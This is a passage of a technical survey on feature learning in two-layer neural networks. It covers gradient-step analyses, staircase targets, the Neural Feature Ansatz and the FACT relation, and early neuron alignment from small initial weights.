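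Random-feature models face a similar barrier even with unlimited data, because with at most $d^{\ell+1-\delta}$ neurons they can fit only polynomials up to degree $\ell$. Linearising the hidden weights raises the maximum degree to $\ell + 1$, because each neuron then contributes $d$ trainable parameters instead of one. In simulations, random features could not beat a constant prediction on a simple quadratic function, and models with linearised hidden weights could not beat one on a cubic. Placing the hidden weights along the relevant axes by hand and training only the output weights brought the error on the cubic well below that of a constant, which shows that the obstacle was the choice of features.

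### One large gradient step

Can gradient descent find the right features without such help? Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved that it can for many polynomials. If the target has degree $p$ and depends on $r$ directions, their two-layer ReLU network needs about

$$n \approx d^2 r + d\, r^p$$

examples, leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how evenly the labels reveal the directions. Consider the target

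$$f^*(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{He}_2(u \cdot x) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{12}}\,\mathrm{He}_3(u \cdot x)$$

in 100 dimensions. Each term accounts for half of the variance. With $r = 1$ and $p = 3$, the formula gives 10,100 examples, compared with 1,000,000 for a kernel.

Almost all of the work happens in a single gradient step. As in Chizat and colleagues' set-up, paired neurons make the initial output zero. With a squared loss and unlimited data, the gradient for neuron $j$ is then

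$$\nabla_{w_j} L = -2 v_j\, \mathbb{E}\big[f^*(x)\, x\, \mathbf{1}[w_j \cdot x > 0]\big].$$

Each example on which the neuron is on pulls $w_j$ along the input $x$, or pushes it the other way, depending on the signs of the label and of $v_j$. To find the average pull, Damian and colleagues expand this expectation in powers of $w_j$. They first subtract any constant and linear part from the labels, so the leading term is

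$$\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(x)\, x\, \mathbf{1}[w_j \cdot x > 0]\big] \approx \frac{H w_j}{\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad H = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla^2 f^*(x)\big].$$

The matrix $H$ is the average of the target's second derivatives. A single-index target curves only along $u$, so $H$ equals $\mathbb{E}[g''(z)]\, u u^\top$. In the example, $g''(z) = 1 + \sqrt{3}\,z$ averages 1, so $H w_j = (u \cdot w_j)\, u$. Every neuron's gradient is therefore almost parallel to $u$, whatever the neuron's initial direction.

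The signal is weak, because a random direction in 100 dimensions typically has an overlap $u \cdot w_j$ of only about 0.1 with $u$. The gradient then has a length of about $2 \times 0.1/\sqrt{2\pi} = 0.08$, while $w_j$ has a length of about 1. A small step would hardly change the neuron. A step of size $\eta = \sqrt d = 10$, however, adds a component of length 0.8 along $u$ or $-u$. Damian and colleagues combine this step with weight decay, which shrinks the existing weights, and set its strength so that it removes the initial weights completely. What remains is

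$$w_j^{\text{new}} \approx \frac{2 \eta\, v_j\, (u \cdot w_j)}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\; u.$$

The neurons then get random biases, which shift the points at which they switch on, and training changes only the output weights. This is again a random-feature model, but its features now depend only on the single number $u \cdot x$. Fitting a cubic in one variable takes few examples. The network is also robust to any change to the input perpendicular to $u$, because such a change leaves $u \cdot x$ the same.

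The $d^2$ in the formula comes from noise in the gradient. With $n$ examples, the measured gradient has a random error of length about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The useful part has length about $1/\sqrt d$, so it exceeds the error only when $n$ is larger than about $d^2$.

Damian and colleagues tested the prediction in 10 dimensions on a target with $\mathrm{He}_2$ and $\mathrm{He}_4$ terms of equal variance, adding noise as large as the signal. The trained network got close to the lowest possible error with only 100 neurons, while random features and the NTK fitted only the quadratic half. In a second experiment, they trained a network on one target and then retrained only its output weights on a different function of the same direction, $\mathrm{He}_3(u \cdot x)$. After training on at least $d^2$ examples of the original task, the network needed only a few new examples to make progress. With too little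 original training, it needed about $d^3$, as a kernel would. This suggests where the useful gradients in a pretrained language model might come from, though the experiment is far simpler.

The theorem requires $H$ to have rank $r$, which means the average curvature must reveal every relevant direction. For $\mathrm{He}_3$ alone, $g''(z) = 6z$ averages to zero, so $H$ vanishes and the argument fails. The training procedure is also artificial, since practitioners do not stop training the hidden layer after one step.

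### How large the step has to be

In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) studied one gradient step with much less data. The numbers of examples and neurons grow in proportion to the dimension, so there may be only a few examples per dimension. At that scale, no rotation-invariant kernel can beat the best linear predictor.

Unlike Damian and colleagues, they keep the linear part of the target, and it dominates the gradient. They proved that all neurons move along nearly the same vector,

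$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i y_i x_i,$$

the average input weighted by its label. If $g$ has a linear part, $\hat\beta$ points partly along $u$.

The step size determines whether this direction shows up in the new weights. Let $\theta$ be the step size multiplied by the linear coefficients of the activation function and of the target. In their formula, with as many neurons as dimensions and many examples per dimension, the squared cosine between $u$ and the leading direction of the hidden weights tends to $1 - 1/\theta^2$ if $\theta$ is above 1, and to zero otherwise. At $\theta = 2$, the limit is 0.75.

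Even if the right direction is visible in the weight matrix, the model may not beat the best linear predictor unless individual neurons respond to that direction. With small steps the learned features beat random ones, but after any fixed number of these steps the model still cannot outperform the best linear predictor. Ba and colleagues proved that a single step larger by a factor of $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of neurons, can outperform that predictor for certain targets. This larger step changes each neuron's output by about as much as its initial size.

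### Many steps and staircases

A target such as $\mathrm{He}_3(u \cdot x)$ has no linear part and no average curvature. Its signal in the first gradient is of order $(u \cdot w_j)^2$, or 0.01 in 100 dimensions. Damian and colleagues estimate that extracting a signal of this order from a single gradient takes about $d^3$ examples, which is no fewer than a kernel needs.

Many small steps are more efficient, because each one can slightly increase the overlap $u \cdot w_j$, which strengthens the next gradient. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, analysed online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one fresh example per step. They estimate that learning $\mathrm{He}_k$ takes about $d^{k-1}$ steps if $k$ is at least 2, so $\mathrm{He}_3$ takes about $d^2$. The estimates for 100 dimensions are as follows.

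| Method | Target | Examples needed | With $d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel | $\mathrm{He}_3$, alone or with $\mathrm{He}_2$ | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 |
| One large step, then output weights | $\mathrm{He}_2$ and $\mathrm{He}_3$ | $d^2 + d$ | 10,100 |
| Online SGD | $\mathrm{He}_3$ alone | $d^2$ | 10,000 |

The figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only their orders of magnitude mean anything. The gap widens with the dimension and the degree.

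With several relevant directions, it also matters how the terms of the target fit together. Let the inputs have coordinates of $\pm 1$, and compare

$$a + ab + abc + abce \qquad \text{with} \qquad abce,$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $e$ are four unknown coordinates out of $d$. A kernel needs about $d^4$ examples for either. SGD can learn the sum like a staircase. It finds $a$ from the linear term, which makes $b$ easier to find from the product $ab$, and so on. The single product offers no such help, and SGD has to find all four coordinates at once.

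Abbe and colleagues measure this difference with the leap of a function. The leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any one term adds, when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. For Gaussian inputs, a new coordinate counts as many times as its degree. The sum has leap 1 and the product has leap 4. They conjecture that online SGD needs about $d^{\max(\text{leap} - 1,\, 1)}$ steps, except for certain special choices of coefficients. In 100 dimensions, this is about 100 steps for the sum and 1,000,000 for the product, compared with 100,000,000 examples for a kernel to learn either.

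They proved a version of the conjecture for a restricted class of functions and two-layer networks with a modified form of SGD. In an earlier paper, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), they had found that a staircase structure is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a two-layer network to learn such a function with a number of examples proportional to $d$. In the later paper, they also ran ordinary SGD on a target with terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates, using 300 neurons and 100 dimensions. Test error stayed nearly flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned another term.

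This weakens any general claim that feature learning makes high-dimensional problems easy. Feature learning helps greatly if a task has easy parts that lead to the harder ones, and much less otherwise. Nobody has shown that photographs or text have this structure in the required sense.

### What a second step adds

Online SGD never uses an example twice, whereas practitioners usually train on the same images many times. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, found that this difference matters as early as the second gradient step. They use the same proportional setting as Ba and colleagues, and again the first step moves all neurons along $\hat\beta$. For the target $\mathrm{He}_3(u \cdot x)$, which has no linear part, $\hat\beta$ is only noise. The second step can add further directions,

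$$\hat\beta_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i y_i\, (\hat\beta \cdot x_i)^k\, x_i, \qquad k = 1, 2, \dots$$

The step sizes determine how many new directions are large enough to stand out. If the two steps grow with the number of neurons $m$ as $m^{\alpha_1}$ and $m^{\alpha_2}$, with both exponents below ½, the number of new directions is $\alpha_2 / (\tfrac12 - \alpha_1)$, rounded down, up to a limit set by the activation function. For example, exponents of 0.3 and 0.4 give two. If the exponents add up to less than ½, no new directions stand out, and two steps on the same data have essentially the same effect as one step of their combined size.

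Reusing the data makes $\hat\beta$ useful even though it is noise. For every training input $x_i$ with label $y_i$, $\hat\beta$ contains the term $y_i x_i / n$, so $\hat\beta \cdot x_i$ includes $y_i \|x_i\|^2 / n$, which is about $(d/n)\, y_i$. The formula for $\hat\beta_2$ multiplies the square of $\hat\beta \cdot x_i$ by $y_i$, so $\hat\beta_2$ includes an average of $y_i^3 x_i$. Although $\mathrm{He}_3(z)$ is uncorrelated with $z$, its cube is correlated with $z$, because the average of $z\,\mathrm{He}_3(z)^3$ is 324. The second step therefore finds $u$ from the cubes of the labels. With fresh data, $\hat\beta \cdot x_i$ has no such $y_i$ term, and Moniri and Hassani proved that the new directions then have no overlap with $u$ in the limit.

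Moniri and Hassani checked this with 20,000 neurons and 40,000 examples in 14,000 dimensions, which is fewer than three examples per dimension. The second-strongest direction of the weights aligned with $u$ when the data were reused, but no direction did when the data were fresh. Abbe and colleagues had conjectured that training on reused data needs about $d^{1.5}$ examples for a target with leap 3, which would be over 1.6 million here. Moniri and Hassani's theorems describe the weights rather than the test error, but the paper cites work in which narrow networks reused about $d$ examples to learn some targets that have no linear part. The estimates for online SGD therefore probably understate how quickly ordinary training can find a direction.

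All of these comparisons assume inputs that vary equally in every direction, whereas real images vary much more along some directions than others. If the labels depend mainly on the high-variance directions, which rotation-invariant kernels learn most easily, a kernel needs far fewer than $d^p$ examples. The theorems prove that learned directions can give a large advantage, but we need to study networks trained on real data to find out whether they do in practice.

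### The Neural Feature Ansatz

Nobody knows in advance which directions matter in a photograph. But in any trained network we can measure which directions a layer amplifies and compare them with the directions to which the output is sensitive. Let $h(x)$ be the input to a layer with weight matrix $W$. The layer turns $h$ into a vector of squared length $h^\top W^\top W h$, so the leading eigenvectors of $W^\top W$ are the directions that it amplifies most. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) measures sensitivity:

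$$\mathrm{AGOP} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_h f(x_i)\, \nabla_h f(x_i)^\top.$$

Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which a small change to $h$ affects the output most on average. The Neural Feature Ansatz, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed, is the conjecture that training makes the two agree:

$$W^\top W \propto (\mathrm{AGOP})^s \quad \text{for some power } s > 0.$$

In the simple case of a single-index target, if every row of $W$ is parallel to $u$, then $W^\top W$ is a multiple of $u u^\top$. The network's output is some function $\hat g(u \cdot x)$, with gradient $\hat g'(u \cdot x)\, u$, so the AGOP is also a multiple of $u u^\top$. For a real task, where $u$ is unknown, we can identify the important directions from a trained model's AGOP.

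Simon, Kunin and colleagues list the ansatz among the simple empirical laws of deep learning. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier experiments confirmed it in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers.

A more demanding test of the ansatz is to build a learning algorithm from it and see whether the algorithm gains the abilities of a neural network. The Recursive Feature Machine is such an algorithm, and it uses a kernel $K(Wx, Wx')$. It starts with $W$ equal to the identity matrix, fits kernel ridge regression, computes the AGOP of the fitted function, sets $W$ to a power of the AGOP, and repeats. Each round's kernel therefore compares inputs mainly along the directions in which the previous round's function changed most.

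Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested this algorithm on 120 standard tabular datasets. Its average accuracy was 85.10%, compared with 83.71% for the same type of kernel without feature learning. Feature learning gave a useful but small gain of 1.4 percentage points, and the fixed kernel was already good at these tasks.

The algorithm also learned the right features on two artificial problems. In the first, the label depended on the sign of a product of two to four coordinates out of 50, and the learned matrix picked out those coordinates. The second was addition modulo 61, where the algorithm trained on half of the sums and reached 100% accuracy on the rest, after the long delay before generalisation that neural networks often show on this task. A kernel method can therefore reproduce some typical neural-network behaviour once its features adapt to the task.

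### A relation that holds at convergence

The ansatz started as an observation, with no proof that it should hold. Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived an alternative from the conditions at the end of training, and presented it at the ICLR 2026 conference under the title *FACT*. Suppose that the training loss includes a weight-decay penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$, with $\lambda > 0$, and that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ multiplies the gradient at the layer's output by the layer's input, so

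$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \nabla_{Wh}\ell_i\; h(x_i)^\top + \lambda W = 0.$$

Multiply from the left by $W^\top$. By the chain rule, $W^\top \nabla_{Wh}\ell_i$ is the gradient $\nabla_h \ell_i$ at the layer's input, and rearranging gives the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT):

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda} \sum_i \nabla_h \ell_i\; h(x_i)^\top.$$

At convergence, the directions a layer amplifies thus come from its inputs, weighted by how strongly the remaining loss depends on them. The relation applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and it has no adjustable exponent. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that FACT generally matched $W^\top W$ more closely than the AGOP did. A Recursive Feature Machine that uses FACT in place of the AGOP reached 85.22% on the tabular datasets.

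The derivation also helps explain why the ansatz usually works. For kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, the AGOP and a version of the FACT matrix are sums over the same pairs of training examples. They differ only in how they weight each pair, and both give more weight to pairs of similar examples. In the modular addition experiment, the two sets of weights were almost exactly proportional.

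When they aren't proportional, the ansatz can fail badly. Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a case with four input coordinates and the target

$$y = \tau x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4, \qquad \tau = 0.02,$$

in which almost every input is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. At that input the second product has no slope, since $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both zero, so the AGOP reflects only $x_1$ and $x_2$. But on the rare other inputs, which occur once in 100,000 draws, the network still has to get $x_3 x_4$ right. That term has a coefficient 50 times larger and takes up most of the weights. After training, $W^\top W$ had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with the FACT matrix and below 0.068 with the AGOP. A network can therefore use most of its weights for directions to which its output is insensitive on typical inputs.

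Depth causes a milder problem, because the power of the AGOP that matches $W^\top W$ depends on the number of layers. Suppose four linear layers together stretch one direction by a factor of 16. With weight decay, each layer stretches it by a factor of 2. In that direction, the first layer's $W^\top W$ is then $2^2 = 4$ and the AGOP is $16^2 = 256$, so the correct power is ¼. For $L$ linear layers it is $1/L$, so the common choice of ½ is right only for two layers.

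FACT requires weight decay, and in the CIFAR-10 networks its correlation with $W^\top W$ stayed low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. It also holds wherever the gradient is zero, including at points a network reaches by memorising random labels. It therefore describes which features a trained network has, but cannot show that they will generalise.

*A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Nyström, 2026) raises a further doubt about how to interpret the agreement. By the chain rule, the AGOP equals $W^\top Q W$, where $Q$ is the corresponding average at the layer's output. If $Q$ were a multiple of the identity matrix, the AGOP would be proportional to $W^\top W$ for any weights, even random ones. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the factors of $W$ that both matrices share. These factors also hide any mismatch in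 directions that $W$ shrinks.

Nyström tests a weaker condition than the ansatz, that $W^\top W$ and the AGOP share their eigenvectors. In experiments with small networks, the error fell about a thousandfold, but the mismatch between the layers' weights and the on-off pattern of their neurons did not fall by a similar factor. In the middle layers of deeper networks, the overall mismatch was small mostly because large contributions cancelled out. Nyström concludes that alignment depends on the layer and the scale of the weights, and does not always result from training. A high correlation between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP is therefore weaker evidence of feature learning than it first appears, although this does not refute the earlier measurements.

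### A kernel that changes during training

On a view between the two camps, kernels describe what a network does, but training changes the kernel. In Damian and colleagues' procedure, fitting the output weights after the large step is ordinary kernel regression, but the kernel now comes from hidden weights that point along $u$. The original kernel had to divide its learning among 171,600 cubic modes in 100 dimensions, while the new one responds only to $u \cdot x$ and has to learn a function of one variable. The NTK changes as well, because its on-off switches now depend on $u \cdot x$ instead of random directions.

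Kernel-target alignment measures how well a kernel suits the labels:

$$A = \frac{y^\top \mathbf{K}\, y}{\|\mathbf{K}\|_F\, \|y\|^2},$$

where $\|\mathbf{K}\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the similarity table $\mathbf{K}$. It equals 1 if the similarity of two inputs is proportional to the product of their labels. A kernel that treats every input as similar only to itself has an alignment of $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.01 with 10,000 examples. High alignment means that the labels lie mostly in modes with large eigenvalues, which kernel regression learns from few examples.

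Ba and colleagues observed this kind of change after a single step. They computed the kernel of the hidden activations on examples not used in the step, and its leading eigenvector correlated with those examples' labels. They also cite experiments in which the NTK of trained networks aligned similarly with the training labels, and others in which the NTK changed fastest in the first few passes through the data. The result on new examples is more informative, because a step along $\sum_i y_i x_i$ can increase alignment with the training labels even if those labels are random. Alignment on the training set alone therefore does not show that a network has learned anything that applies to other inputs.

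If the kernel stops changing early in training, the formulas for kernel regression may still predict the rest of training. But they require the kernel as an input, and a network's final kernel depends on the directions its hidden weights turn towards at the start.

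## How neurons turn towards a few directions early in training

When a network starts from very small weights, its neurons settle on their directions before it has fitted any of the data. In *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) trained a network with 200 hidden neurons on five points, at $x = -2, -1, 0, 1, 2$, with labels 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Such a network can fit these points in infinitely many ways. The network learned an irregular curve from large initial weights, but usually joined the points with straight lines when the initial weights were small.

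Each neuron adds a kink to the curve at the input where it switches on. Early in training, the kinks gathered at a few positions while the loss stayed almost constant. The loss then fell as the neurons grew. Training from small weights thus has an alignment phase, in which neurons turn while they are still small, and a fitting phase, in which they grow until the network matches the labels.

### The alignment equation

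Take the two-layer network from the first section, with the loss $\tfrac12 (f(x_i) - y_i)^2$ on each example and very small gradient steps. An example affects a neuron only if the neuron is on for it, so

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = v_j \sum_{i:\, w_j \cdot x_i > 0} \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)\, x_i .$$

While all the weights are small, $f(x_i)$ is close to zero and each error is almost equal to the label. The sum is then approximately

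$$c(w_j) = \sum_{i:\, w_j \cdot x_i > 0} y_i x_i,$$

the label-weighted sum of the training points that activate the neuron. It depends on the neuron's direction but not on its size or on the other neurons.

Suppose also that $|v_j| = \|w_j\|$ at the start, which training with very small steps preserves. Let $u_j = w_j/\|w_j\|$ be the neuron's direction and $s_j$ the sign of $v_j$. Then

$$\frac{du_j}{dt} = s_j \big[c(u_j) - (u_j \cdot c(u_j))\, u_j\big], \qquad \frac{d \log \|w_j\|}{dt} = s_j\, u_j \cdot c(u_j).$$

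The first formula is the alignment equation. Its bracketed term is the part of $c(u_j)$ perpendicular to the neuron, so the neuron turns towards the label-weighted sum if its output weight is positive and away from it if the weight is negative.

Neither right-hand side depends on the size of the weights. A neuron that starts a thousand times smaller therefore turns just as fast, but takes longer to reach ordinary size. Growth is at most exponential, so the time needed to grow from size $\epsilon$ to ordinary size increases like $\log(1/\epsilon)$. This is why small initial weights separate the two phases.

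### Two points at right angles

Let the training set be $e_1 = (1, 0)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1)$, both with label $+1$, and consider a neuron with a positive output weight at an angle $\theta$ from $e_1$. If it starts between the two points, both activate it and $c = (1, 1)$. The alignment equation becomes

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \cos\theta - \sin\theta,$$

which is positive below 45 degrees and negative above. Every neuron between the points therefore settles at 45 degrees, along their average.

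During this phase, $w_j$ grows along the diagonal while its perpendicular component stays constant, so the neuron turns towards the diagonal. If it starts at 5 degrees, it is about 37 times longer by the time it reaches 44 degrees. With an initial length of one millionth, its output on either point is still only about a billionth, so treating $f$ as zero was justified.

Neurons that start elsewhere end up elsewhere:

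| Starting angle | Points that activate the neuron | Final direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 90° | $e_1$ and $e_2$ | 45° |
| 90° to 180° | $e_2$ | $e_2$ |
| 180° to 270° | none | unchanged |
| 270° to 360° | $e_1$ | $e_1$ |

A neuron in the third row is dead, so it receives no gradient and never moves. Neurons in the second and fourth rows stop at a single point only because the points are exactly orthogonal. If the angle between the points were slightly less than 90 degrees, a neuron turning towards $e_2$ would become active on $e_1$ before reaching $e_2$ and would continue towards the average. For orthogonal data in general, *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that neurons align with sums over different subsets of the training points.

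### A limited number of directions

The alignment equation describes gradient ascent, over vectors $u$ of length one, on the function

$$G(u) = u \cdot c(u) = \sum_i y_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x_i).$$

Neurons with positive output weights turn in the direction that increases $G$, and those with negative output weights turn in the direction that decreases it. Maennel and colleagues call the strict local maxima and minima of $G$ extremal vectors. In the two-point example, $G$ equals $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ for directions between the points and has a maximum at 45 degrees.

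The function $G$ is linear in $u$ as long as the same training points stay active, so each set of active points allows at most one extremal vector. With $n$ points in $d$ dimensions there are at most about $n^d$ such sets, whatever the network's width, and in experiments far fewer had an extremal vector. Maennel and colleagues concluded that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, a trained two-layer network of any width approaches one of a finite list of functions that depends only on the training data. If the $n$ inputs lie on a line, these functions have at most $2n + 1$ kinks.

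In one experiment, the training points came from a W-shaped line. The learned function's kinks gathered at the bends of the W, so its complexity depended on the target and not on the number of examples. On MNIST, adding neurons one at a time to imitate the idealised theory gave about the same test accuracy as ordinary training when there were many examples, but clearly lower accuracy when there were few. The limit of vanishing weights therefore leaves out something that helps ordinary networks generalise.

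### How small the weights have to be

With weights of finite size, the approximation $f \approx 0$ eventually fails, and the neurons have to finish turning before it does. In *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024) bound how long the turning takes. They assume that any two inputs have a positive inner product if their labels match and a negative one if their labels differ. They measure this separation by the constant $\mu > 0$, the smallest value of $y_i y_k \cos(x_i, x_k)$ over all pairs.

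Under this assumption, a neuron with a positive output weight can switch on for positive points and switch off for negative ones, but never the reverse. This is because, whenever a point is about to switch on or off, the sum $c$ has a positive inner product with $y_i x_i$ and pushes the neuron to the correct side. The set of active points can therefore change at most $n$ times. With $k$ points active, the next change comes within a time of order $1/(k\sqrt\mu)$, and adding up these waits gives a total of order

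$$t_1 \sim \frac{\log n}{\sqrt{\mu}}.$$

By then, each neuron is either dead or active on every point in one class and none in the other. The loss then falls to zero at a rate of $1/t$, and the hidden weights end up close to a matrix of rank two or less.

The approximation holds only for a time of order $\frac1n \log\frac{1}{\epsilon\sqrt m}$, where $\epsilon$ is the initial scale and $m$ the number of neurons. The theorem requires $\epsilon$ to be at most about $n^{-n/\sqrt\mu}/\sqrt m$ so that alignment finishes within this time. With 100 examples and $\mu = 0.25$, the factor $n^{-n/\sqrt\mu}$ is $10^{-400}$, ignoring constants, which is too small to store in double precision.

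In practice, much larger initial weights seem to be enough. Min and colleagues trained 50 neurons to tell MNIST 0s from 1s, with initial weights of about $10^{-6}$. They subtracted the average image from every input because raw pixel values are never negative, so no two raw images can have a negative inner product. The neurons were well aligned with the sums of the two classes after about 2,000 iterations, and the loss began to fall after about 3,000. The alignment then weakened somewhat, perhaps because the images satisfy the assumption only approximately and some neurons also had to fit images of the other class.

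### When alignment prevents a fit

Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, dropped the requirement of separated classes. They proved that, for general data, if $G$ has no saddle points and the initial weights are small enough, almost all neurons either align with extremal vectors or are left dead. Nobody has worked out in general how the threshold for "small enough" depends on the data, but it does not depend on the width of the network.

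They then found a dataset on which such a network never fits its training data. A version of it has inputs at $-0.9$, $0$ and $0.9$, with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Each input also has a second coordinate equal to 1, which gives the neurons biases. Two neurons are enough to fit these points with a V shape. But any two of the three input vectors have a positive inner product, so all living neurons with positive output weights turn towards the same direction,

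$$\sum_i y_i x_i = (0,\ 2.1).$$

A neuron in this direction is active for all three inputs, so together these neurons compute a linear function. Boursier and Flammarion proved that, for any network width, training converges to the best linear fit, which is the constant 0.7.

The predictions are then too low by 0.3 at the two outer inputs and too high by 0.6 in the middle. A ReLU is convex in its input, so its average over the outer points is at least as large as its value in the middle. A neuron with a negative output weight would therefore add at least as much error at the outer points as it removed in the middle. A neuron with a positive output weight that was on for just one outer point would reduce the error, but the alignment phase has turned all such neurons towards other directions.

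This result is compatible with theorems that infinitely wide networks reach zero training loss, because those theorems assume smooth activation functions or unlimited data, and under these assumptions neurons keep pointing in all directions. The failure also depends on the initial output weights being at least as large as the hidden ones, which prevents the output weights from changing sign. Without that condition, the network fits these three points, but on another dataset the researchers saw it end up equivalent to a network of five neurons when eight were necessary. They suggest that an intermediate initial scale may be the best compromise. Over-alignment is therefore a possible reason why stronger feature learning doesn't always help. The researchers also suspect that the resulting simple functions may still predict well on new inputs.

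### After alignment

In other settings, neurons move on from their first common direction. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, let two student neurons learn the target

$$f^*(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v_1 \cdot x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v_2 \cdot x),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are unit vectors at most 90 degrees apart and the inputs are Gaussian, with unlimited data. If $v_1 = e_1$ and $v_2 = e_2$, both students first turn towards the 45-degree direction, as in the two-point example. They grow along it until they have removed most of the error that neurons in this direction can remove. The remaining error then pushes them apart, one towards $v_1$ and the other towards $v_2$. Li, Wu and colleagues proved that this target has no bad local minima as long as neither student's weights are zero, and that almost every starting point leads to the exact solution.

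These neurons separate, while those in the three-point example do not, because the training data differ. In the three-point example, all three points activate every aligned neuron, so the neurons keep receiving the same sum $c$. Gaussian inputs fall on both sides of any neuron's switching plane, so two neurons with even slightly different directions receive different gradients and can drift apart.

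Alignment can also last. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, studied a linear target $\beta\, u \cdot x$ with Gaussian inputs. They trained both layers with ordinary SGD on one example at a time from a fixed training set, which is closer to practice than infinitely small steps. The average pull on a neuron's hidden weights is

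$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta (u \cdot x)\, x\, \mathbf{1}[w_j \cdot x > 0]\big] = \tfrac{\beta}{2}\, u,$$

multiplied by $v_j$, regardless of where the neuron points. From small enough initial weights, every neuron gets close to $u$ or $-u$ and stays there while the network fits the target. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) analysed the same problem with two neurons, which have no other way to fit it exactly. With four or more neurons there are infinitely many other exact solutions, and training still picks an aligned one. But all exact solutions give the same prediction for every input, so in this case the choice between them makes no difference to generalisation.

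### Random features as a starting point

*Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) showed how training can turn nearly useless random features into good ones on a harder classification task. The data form four tight clusters, where those centred at $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$ have label $+1$ and those centred at $\mu_2$ and $-\mu_2$ have label $-1$. The vectors $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are perpendicular and have unit length. This is a version of the XOR problem, on which no linear classifier does better than guessing. An adversary may flip a small fraction of the labels.

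In $d$ dimensions, a random neuron typically has a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt d$ with $\mu_1$, but this is enough. In the label-weighted sum $c$, the clusters at $\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$ pull a neuron with a positive output weight in opposite directions, and the pulls would cancel if equal numbers of points from each activated it. Within a cluster, the points vary by at most about $1/\sqrt d$ along any one direction, so a neuron that leans slightly towards $\mu_1$ is activated by noticeably more than half of that cluster and noticeably less than half of the opposite one, and the surplus pulls it towards $\mu_1$.

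After one large gradient step, the cosine is of order one, so it no longer shrinks as the dimension grows. Further steps make these neurons longer and keep them nearly perpendicular to the centres of the other class. Frei and colleagues proved that the network then fits every training label, including the flipped ones, and that its test error is close to the fraction of flipped labels. The minimum number of neurons required is constant, apart from a logarithmic dependence on the allowed failure probability.

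This result partly supports both sides of the debate. The useful directions are already present among the random features, but so weakly that training has to amplify them. The result doesn't prove that a fixed kernel would fail. These inputs vary far more along $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ than along any other direction, which suits rotation-invariant kernels.

The proof also requires training to stop after a constant number of steps. In experiments with 15% of labels flipped, the network fit the wrong labels when trained for longer. This lowered test accuracy when there were many more examples than dimensions, but accuracy stayed at 85%, the best possible, when there were many more dimensions than examples.

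### A neuron that never aligns

For addition modulo a prime $p$, the directions that neurons turn towards are waves. Each hidden neuron can have an input weight $u(a)$ for each first number $a$, an input weight $v(b)$ for each second number $b$, and an output weight $w(c)$ for each possible answer $c$. After training, a neuron's $u$, $v$ and $w$ often follow waves of the same frequency around the circle of numbers from 0 to $p - 1$. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the phases of these input and output waves line up while the neuron's weights are still small, much as directions do in the alignment phase.

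Memana (2026) proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a neuron can be active at the start and still not end up with a single frequency. In the counterexample, a single ReLU neuron is initially on for only one entry of the addition table, $0 + 0$, and its output weight for the correct answer is lower than for the others. Its activation therefore raises the outputs for wrong answers relative to the correct one, so gradient descent reduces the activation. The activation reaches zero before the output weights have recovered, and the neuron is then dead. Its final weights are spread equally over all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies, which gives each a share of 1/30 if $p = 61$.

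In a second construction, which the language model GPT-5.6 Sol helped to develop, the neuron stays active but only memorises one entry of the table, and its weights approach the same even spread. Both outcomes have a positive probability with Gaussian initial weights. That probability is presumably tiny for large $p$, since the constructions need the neuron to be off for all but one of the $p^2$ entries, or 3,720 of 3,721 for $p = 61$. Memana also leaves open what happens with activation functions that are positive everywhere and with optimisers such as Adam. The result shows that alignment isn't guaranteed for every neuron, but one neuron cannot learn the whole table anyway, and the result doesn't contradict the theory for wider networks with small initial weights.

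### Deeper networks

Most proofs of early alignment are for two-layer ReLU networks. Other activation functions, such as polynomials, weight the training points differently and can turn neurons towards different directions. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a review, describes extending the proofs to more than two layers as a wide-open problem, although Boursier and Flammarion cite experiments that found early alignment in more complex networks.

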